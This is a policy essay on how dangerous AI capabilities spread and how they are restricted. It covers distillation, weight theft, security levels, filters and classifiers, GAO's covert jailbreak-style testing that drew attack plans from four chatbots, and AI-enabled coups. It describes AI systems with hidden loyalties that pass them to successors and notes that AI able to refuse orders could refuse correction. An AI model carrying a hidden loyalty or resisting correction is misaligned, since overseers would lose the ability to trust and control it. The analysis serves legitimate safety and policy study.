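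In practice, some followers have been much faster. Epoch AI's index gives nearly identical scores to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the version of DeepSeek-R1 released three months later. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth of the computing power. With efficiency gains of 3 times a year, an eightfold saving should take almost two years. The estimates are uncertain, and Anthropic may have used more computing power than it needed. A follower also knows that the capability is achievable, and it may have learned from other companies' models as well as from its own experiments.

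The leading developers' costs keep rising because they keep trying to build something better, so frontier AI may remain the business of a few rich companies. But a dangerous system doesn't become less dangerous when a better one exists. The risk of misuse therefore depends on the price of a fixed, dangerous level of ability, which falls over time.

Governments can slow this route by controlling chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists the ways around such controls: smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and making chips domestically. A large state could make its own chips, but a small terrorist group could hardly do so.

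### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A follower can use a leader's model as the teacher and benefit from some of the leader's work without the leader's costs. Companies often use distillation legitimately, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Distillation is *adversarial* when the teacher's owner hasn't given permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) explains that adversarial distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

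The speed of this route depends on how many useful answers the follower can collect and how long it takes to train on them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million to Z.ai in 17 days, and about 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days. These total about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February figure, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting them.

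In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a leading one could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic thinks the distilled model picks up the leading model's general ability to reason, which is useful for almost everything. If so, blocking questions about viruses won't be enough to stop distillation from spreading biological skills.

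Restricting access to the teacher model seems to help. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Z.ai tried to learn cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. It then tried an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its employees thought these had weaker safeguards. So a careful developer can protect its own model fairly well, but the follower will learn from whichever comparable model has the weakest protection.

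OpenAI gave its own account on November 20, 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the company was acting against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* focuses on protecting the model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering. These steps help a student model because they often contain information the final answer leaves out. In OpenAI's internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. When they targeted reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 percent to 0.9 percent.

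These improvements are impressive, but they don't mean that distillation has become 270 times harder. OpenAI ran the test itself and chose the attackers. Even a very low success rate can yield a lot at this scale. If 0.2 percent of 151 million attempts worked, an attacker would have about 300,000 pieces of hidden reasoning. A student model can also still learn from the visible answers. OpenAI compared a student trained on the exact reasoning with one trained on what an ordinary user sees. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the first generally did better after the initial training. After further training, it was ahead only when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, and it did worse with less. Hiding the reasoning probably slows the transfer of skills, but it's hard to say by how much.

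American AI companies have a commercial interest in presenting distillation as a security problem, since the student models compete with their own. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) noted that the companies had alleged a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that the technique is standard across the industry and that learning from closed models has always been a gray area. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied that AI companies generally do such things. None of this slows the spread of capabilities, but it does make a clean ban on distillation unlikely, because the same act is ordinary engineering when the teacher model's owner agrees to it.

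### Theft

Theft can cut the delay to zero, because a thief needs only enough time to get in and copy the model's weights. It can even happen before the developer has told anyone the model exists. How likely theft is depends on how well developers protect the weights. A thief may also take the research ideas behind a model, which wouldn't provide the capability at once but would speed up independent development.

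A stolen model may still stay in few hands. A government that steals one has good reasons to keep it to itself, so the number of holders might go from one to two and stay there for a while. If a criminal group steals a model and posts it online, the result is about the same as an open release, but without anyone having judged the model safe to publish.

### How much time restriction buys

Suppose a closed model first reaches some dangerous capability in September 2026. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will have it between January and April 2027. Epoch AI has found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the leading models within about a year, so someone might be able to run a model with that capability at home by September 2027.

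AISI built a simulated company network with serious defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to take over the network. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026, succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, did it for $168. The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results still show a real change in what a model can do alone. If the usual lag holds, people with no account at any AI company could have a model with similar abilities by the spring of 2027.

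The possibility of theft makes an average delay misleading. If the weights have a 20 percent chance of being stolen on the first day, and the delay is otherwise six months, the average delay is 4.8 months. But defenders get either six months or none, and if the thief leaves no trace, they won't know which.

These delays are short for any one capability, but they recur because closed models keep improving. As long as the lag lasts, defenders with early access will usually have tools several months ahead of those anyone can download. Whether this gives them a lasting advantage depends on what they do with it.

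### What the time is for

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Toner argues that trying to keep a capability from spreading will eventually fail, because the cost of reproducing it falls until too many people can afford it. Continuing to prevent its spread would then require monitoring more and more people and computers. She calls the interval between the first expensive version and the widespread cheap one an adaptation buffer, and wants society to use it to build defenses. Her argument assumes that defenders can make enough progress during the buffer for the capability's spread to be tolerable, but not that defense is always easier than attack.

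Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about defense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue for *resilience*, society's ability to withstand misuse wherever it comes from. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put most protections outside the model, such as in email filters and bank checks. They also think defenders will often gain at least as much from AI as attackers, as software companies do when they use automated tools to find their own bugs. If so, restricting AI can make things worse, because it keeps the tools from many defenders and makes everyone depend on a few companies.

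Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, favor *denial*, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to the material for nuclear bombs and proposes tracking the chips and guarding the weights. They assume that attackers have the advantage in some fields, above all biology. They also worry about power and water systems, which often run on old software that is slow to repair. If one successful attack can kill millions and nobody can build a defense in time, stopping the capability from spreading is much better than preparing for it to spread.

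Computer security provides some evidence from 2026. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a new paper on the 13 large American firms that got early access to Mythos Preview. The firms disclosed about 120 percent more software flaws than expected from a comparison with Chinese firms. The figure was about 40 percent when they were compared with large non-Chinese firms, which seems the fairer test. Anthropic also chose the 13 firms itself. Still, if the paper is right, defenders found more flaws while most people had no access to the strongest model.

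Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing the fixes had effectively given attackers a chance to exploit the flaws before users were protected, without the users knowing. Defenders therefore need to use the months of delay both to find flaws and to get updates to people much faster.

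Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry named Black October. Lambert still mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He expects an expensive period of adjustment and trusts people to manage. He may be right, but the absence of a disaster in the first two months is only modest evidence, since criminals also need time to learn to use new tools.

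For cyberattacks, the evidence seems to favor Toner's position, provided that defenders use the delay to make repairs. A four-month delay is long enough for a company that can update its software in four weeks, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment would still be exposed for about twenty months.

Biology is harder for everyone in this dispute. Nobody can use the delay to make a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Governments could use it for general preparations such as watching for outbreaks and stockpiling masks, but these take years rather than months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore have good reason to want denial in biology, but the lag figures are grounds for doubting that denying people the AI models will work for long. Controls on materials, such as monitoring DNA orders, could keep working after the models have spread, and governments can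 impose them before a dangerous model exists.

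## Locking up the weights and screening the users

To keep a dangerous model away from bad operators, a developer must stop people from copying the weights and stop its own customers from using the model to do harm. Success at one does little for the other, because a thief who has the weights can ignore the customer checks, and a customer who gets past the checks has no need to steal anything. Restriction can delay bad operators by at most about the several months that open models lag behind closed ones, and by less if the developer fails at either job.

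### Five levels of security for the weights

Most discussions of how to secure model weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND. Sella Nevo and five co-authors listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and asked roughly thirty experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each level should stop.

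| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defense |
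| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

SL2 includes guards and encryption, but its definition leaves out insiders, who are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The wording is more cautious at the top level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

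RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They may disagree partly because few people have seen the evidence. Many of the national security experts said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

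Even a fairly secure system has to survive many attempts. For illustration, if each serious operation independently had a 5 percent chance of success, and four states each tried once a year for three years, the chance that at least one got the weights would be about 46 percent. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

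The defender has one advantage in the enormous size of the file. Two terabytes would take less than half an hour to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying would take 23 days, and someone might notice the theft in that time. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and others thinking they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

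No such limit protects the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these ideas are spread across documents, code and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

### What the top level would cost

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the first detailed requirements for SL5. They belong to a nonprofit task force whose contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

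Under the draft, the developer would do its training and research on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. Any large transfer between enclaves would have to use encrypted physical media, which in practice means someone carrying drives. Training one model at several sites normally requires the sites to exchange results far more often than a courier could manage. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible, and they suggest a daily exchange of drives only as a speculative alternative for one kind of training.

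Everyday research would slow down too, because developers would have to test and sign every piece of code before it could run near the weights. If approval took a day, a researcher who now tries five variations in a day would need a working week. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who was then helping to lead the task force, said that the extreme secrecy between teams in most government programs would hurt productivity too much to be workable at AI companies. American security clearances are too slow for the industry, many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and its engineers don't want to move to the desert.

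She also listed as an open question whether a developer could still run a model for customers at SL5. RAND had doubts too, and thought that standard products and practices couldn't defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for the plan to keep AI in responsible hands, which was supposed to deliver medicines and economic growth by serving vetted customers. The best protection currently imaginable suits a model that hardly anyone outside the developer uses, and the draft's main example is a developer that mostly uses its AI internally, to automate its own research.

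Companies have weak incentives to pay for any of this. Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if its model is compromised, and that it falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. He says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wants the government to own them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that Security Level 5 requires things only a government can supply, such as counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators.

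### What developers promise in 2026

Developers say little in public about how secure their weights are. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind.

Developers' published policies mostly contain conditional promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have such a policy. Anthropic describes the principle behind its original policy as "if-then", meaning that if a model passes a threshold of dangerous ability, the developer must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. This lets a developer avoid paying for heavy security before it has anything dangerous to protect. But some security measures take years to build, and a model can pass a threshold in one training run.

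Google DeepMind updated its policy in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's standard for models that pose misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to Security Level 2. The highest level in the previous version was Security Level 4, which iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* says was for models that could fully automate the work of any team improving Google's AI. So a model that could help a terrorist would have protection against terrorists and criminals, but not much against a foreign intelligence service. This makes more sense if the main concern is a lone attacker than if it is war.

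Anthropic's current policy combines filters, access controls and security measures with a public list of goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that one goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security, and that Anthropic says missing its goals would reflect poorly on it. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the projects. This is progress, but it is still a long way from having that level of security in place.

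### Security first, and who would hold the key

Some strategists think governments should make security the center of AI policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants to protect both the weights and the research secrets, mainly from the Chinese government, and he considered the leading companies' security hopelessly inadequate. He doubts that private firms can protect themselves against a major state, so he expects the US government to take charge of a national project, with the core researchers at a secure site. The government would then control the weights and the secrets, so its trustworthiness would be crucial.

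Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that securing the weights solves alignment. He considers controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem, though he expects researchers to solve it with AI systems doing much of the work. He argues that security helps by protecting a country's lead, some of which it can give up to work on safety, and that an isolated data center is a first obstacle to a system that tries to copy itself out. Both points seem right, but the lead helps only if the people in charge slow down, and isolation doesn't change what the system is trying to do. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but their draft so far contains no measures specific to it.

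*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, also proposes guarding chips and weights against terrorists. Under its plan, however, several great powers, rather than one government, would have advanced AI and would deter one another from using it to seize dominance. A state that saw a rival attempting this could sabotage the rival's project with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, a strike on its data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues against a national crash project like the one Aschenbrenner expects, because rivals would notice it and respond.

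*Superintelligence Strategy* counts loss of control among the main dangers, particularly if AI systems begin improving AI faster than people can follow. Deterrence might discourage a reckless government from starting that process, but it wouldn't help a careful government run it safely. Deterrence is also in some tension with SL5, because it works only if rivals can see roughly what each side is doing, and SL5 is meant to keep them from seeing much. Perhaps inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without going near the weights, but someone would have to design the security to allow that.

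### How developers screen requests

The second job is to stop customers from misusing a model through the developer's own service. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review, describes five current practices. Developers filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test what it can do before release. After release, they monitor use and control access. The test results help them decide how strict the other four practices should be.

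In refusal training, the developer gives the model a high score for declining a harmful request. The method takes few resources, but it runs into the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described with their persuasive email, because a student of bomb disposal and a bomber may both ask how a detonator works. Under OpenAI's published rules, quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine elsewhere. The rule is sensible, but the model has to judge intent from context that comes mostly from the user.

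A *classifier* here is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. The developer can update it without retraining the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The share that succeeded was 86 percent without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model and refused a further 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. This is a big improvement, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and a few people later got past the safeguards in a public challenge.

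Developers can also remove hazardous material from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats. The resulting models resisted extensive further training on the missing material, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. Unlike a classifier, this protection stays with the weights if someone steals or publishes them. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the request. The method is also much harder to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge a model needs to repair software is also useful for attacking it.

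Developers can check who their users are, monitor conversations for suspicious patterns, and close accounts. A single refused question about a toxin is weak evidence of bad intent. Forty from a new account with a false name are stronger evidence, but a developer can only spot that pattern if it keeps records.

Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers, concludes that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. Developers therefore use several at once. If refusal training and a classifier each stop 90 percent of malicious requests, and their failures are independent, only 1 percent get through. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a request that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model's refusal training may get past the classifier for the same reason.

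### The arithmetic of rare requests

When almost all requests are innocent, even a very good filter can flag far more innocent requests than malicious ones. For example, a service might receive 100 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. If its filter catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones, it stops 99 malicious requests but also flags about 100,000 innocent ones. Only about one flagged request in a thousand is malicious.

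Suppose the developer makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99.9 percent of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. On average, it stops 0.9 more malicious requests than before and flags about 900,000 more innocent ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm could come from the request that would otherwise get through. It clearly isn't worthwhile for a fraudulent email, but it could be for help with a pandemic virus, if the help really made a difference.

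A second check helps considerably. A slower program that costs more to run could reexamine only the 100,000 or so flagged requests. If it recognized 95 percent of the malicious ones and cleared 99 percent of the innocent ones, about 94 malicious and 1,000 innocent requests would remain, few enough for people to review. However, five more malicious requests would get through.

But the false alarms aren't spread evenly among users. A virologist may trigger a biology filter every day, while a teenager who wants help with a history essay almost never will. People who defend computer networks regularly ask about flaws and intrusions, as attackers do. An error rate of 0.1 percent over all users can therefore make a model nearly useless to the few thousand people best able to protect everyone else. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* treats this as a central dilemma, since measures against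 misuse shouldn't interfere too much with beneficial uses.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each malicious request has a 1 percent chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, someone who sends 300 has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes an account after five flagged requests, the chance per account drops to about 5 percent, and the attacker would need 14 accounts for an even chance of success. This protection therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open new accounts. The distillers whom Anthropic accused in February 2026 had about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

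### A covert test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested such safeguards from the attacker's side. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, describes tests that investigators ran that spring on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without the companies' knowledge. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards of all four reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but each platform still supplied usable attack plans in under 12 hours.

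GAO withheld its prompts and didn't say which platform produced which plan. Its investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, overlooked barriers and an attack date when the expected event wasn't taking place. According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.

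GAO tested each platform with one scenario and agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms' safeguards. Still, GAO's success on all four platforms is some evidence about safeguards in general. A determined investigator with an even chance of getting past each platform's safeguards would succeed on all four only about 6 percent of the time.

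In its reply, Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, as WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports. It mainly objected that GAO hadn't measured uplift, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Anthropic is right that the test didn't measure uplift. People planned bombings long before chatbots existed, and the test doesn't show how much longer the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. GAO tested whether the safeguards hold and found that they didn't.

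OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It reviewed 325 responses and found that three fell short of its policies. It then reran the requests on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused the three prompts in question. Nobody outside the company has verified these findings. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT responded acceptably about 99 percent of the time, much like the illustrative filter, yet the investigators still got what they wanted.

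Google said that the tests involved earlier models and that it had improved its safeguards since. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the same. It added that it moderates users according to risk and considers paid American accounts like GAO's lower risk than free or foreign ones. This is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but an attacker with an American address and a credit card would have faced lighter checks. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

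Kevin Walsh of GAO said in a video interview on FedScoop, produced by GAO, that this technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. If he is right, better filters will help only up to a point, and the developer has to learn about its customers in some other way.

### Letting some people in first

*Tiered release* means giving people different versions of a model, or giving some people access before others. OpenAI tried a simple form in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories. OpenAI feared automated spam and fake news, so it published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August. By the time it published the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists at Brown University had already published their own version of the full-sized model in August.

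In 2019 everyone eventually got the same model, but in 2026 access depends more on who the user is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including the 13 large American firms mentioned earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

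Screening users can be much better for defenders than a filter. A developer that knows it is dealing with a bank's security team can allow questions it would block from a stranger. There are also far fewer strangers to screen.

The security of a tier then depends on everybody inside it. If each of the 13 firms lets 1,000 employees use the model, and each employee has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it or losing control of a login, the developer should expect 1.3 incidents a year, with about a 73 percent chance of at least one. These figures are invented too, but they show that a short list of firms can still give many people access. Anthropic's September report found no misuse of Mythos, but a thief using a stolen login may be hard to distinguish from its owner.

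A stolen login does much less damage than a public release because the developer can revoke it once someone notices. A well-run access tier probably keeps the strongest capabilities from amateurs and ordinary criminals while the lag lasts. A leading state, however, can try to steal the weights, and according to Nevo, nobody has yet built a facility that could stop it without making the model much less useful.

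Tiered access probably does the most harm to defenders who aren't on the list. A large bank gets access, but a rural hospital may not, and neither may a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. When an open-weight model with similar abilities comes out some months later, they will get it on the same day as criminals. Until then, they benefit from large firms' early access only through the repairs those firms make to shared software. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says of biological misuse that society needs its own protections to complement technical safeguards. For the hospital, such protections might mean money for newer equipment and someone to keep it up to date.

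## Whether the people left in charge can be trusted

Screening customers and securing the weights don't limit what a developer does with its own model. If anything, they add to the developer's power, because it can still use the model and hardly anyone else can. So the better the restrictions work, the more depends on the third premise, that the people who keep the capability will use it well.

### How AI could make a coup easier

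Until now, nobody has been able to seize a country without a lot of help. Somebody has to drive the tanks, arrest the ministers and keep the electricity on, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take over, but soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that advanced AI could do the work of people who might refuse to take part in a coup. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, perhaps even in an established democracy. Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each has a 99 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 go along is about 0.7 percent. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance that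 all ten go along is about 90 percent. The real increase would be smaller, because soldiers watch what others do and a coup can survive some refusals, but replacing people with AI would probably still make a coup more likely to succeed.

Present systems couldn't replace so many people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes AI that might, because it would carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, as a smart employee would, and with more skill than the most capable humans. Developers have begun handing work over to AI inside their own companies. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms of the company that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

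In the simplest version of such a coup, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone. Armies change their equipment slowly, so this would take years, and people could object along the way. But each purchase might look like ordinary modernization.

A *hidden loyalty* would be harder to oppose. A system with one appears to serve its official operator but serves somebody else. A defense ministry might buy a system, test it and believe it is aligned to the ministry, when it is really aligned to an executive at the developer. If that system then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A spy or a rogue employee might also try to install a hidden loyalty.

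Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access to advanced AI. Developers use their best models internally before they sell them, if they sell them at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls this privileged access and notes that a company can use such a model to automate its own AI research. A few executives could have thousands of copies of the model planning strategy, looking for software flaws or designing weapons months before anyone else had comparable help. They could gain a great deal of power this way before they needed any soldiers.

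A sudden coup with anything like today's systems is very unlikely, because it would still require physical force, and the courts, the press and crowds could still oppose it. This is less reassuring about a government that has spent ten years handing its police work, logistics and record-keeping to machines. A leader who did this would also have dismissed the people best placed to intervene if the machines stopped obeying him.

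Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would require developers to make rules against using AI to seize power, enforce them on their own executives, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

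The rules would do the most good if the AI refused unlawful orders, as the soldiers did in 1991. But somebody has to train it to refuse, and the same person may be able to train it to stop refusing. So the audits and the separate suppliers seem essential. If a ministry divides its systems equally among three unconnected suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI compromises only about a third of them. Such rules should also be easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who would otherwise be in a position to stage a coup.

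### The argument from obedience

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues more generally in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023) that a sufficiently capable intent-aligned system would concentrate power in its operators' hands because it obeys them. Given time, Friederich argues, someone would almost certainly exploit that power catastrophically, which could lead to human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

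Even a small yearly risk that someone exploits the power becomes large over time. If the risk is 2 percent a year, it adds up to about 33 percent over 20 years and 87 percent over a century. Choosing an admirable first operator doesn't help much, since operators retire, die and lose elections.

The weak point is the assumption that the figure stays at 2 percent, since the first holders could use their early years to limit what later ones can do. Several democracies have kept control of powerful armies for over a century, although the same arithmetic would have made that look unlikely. But those armies consisted of people who could refuse orders, and obedient AI would remove that check.

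Friederich would rather have liberal democracies, if they allow such AI at all, develop it over generations. The resulting system would be "symbiotic" with people instead of obedient to an operator, though he is tentative about what this would look like. A system that can refuse a tyrant's orders can also refuse to have its mistakes corrected, so his proposal makes it much more important to give the system good values.

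### Promises that a developer can change

Outsiders can't directly observe whether a developer's leaders mean well, but they can more easily check whether the developer keeps its promises when doing so is against its interests, and whether anyone else could make it keep them.

Anthropic has presented itself as more safety-conscious than the other leading companies. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

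A sensible argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the careless ones end up with the best models. But this was equally true when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among the reasons to ask what sort of company Anthropic now is. According to thezvi, Amodei answered with his own list, which included SB 53 (a California AI safety law), very aggressive biology filters, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices required substantial sacrifices from Anthropic. They are fairly good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient.

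In November, Amodei (2026) added another commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot check what a company believes, and the company has strong reasons not to reach that conclusion. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability can help justify the share price.

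The American government's main contribution so far is also a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

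This is a decent outline of how a careful company might organize itself. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and help decide what the audit involves. The accord's controls mostly address what models might do or enable. They would be of limited use against a chief executive with a loyal model, and they don't restrict the president at all.

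### Letting outsiders look

Independent evaluators tested leading models before the accord, but usually on the developer's terms. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published findings. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers still couldn't tell what it would have published without that approval.

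On September 12, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Altman replied that this was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

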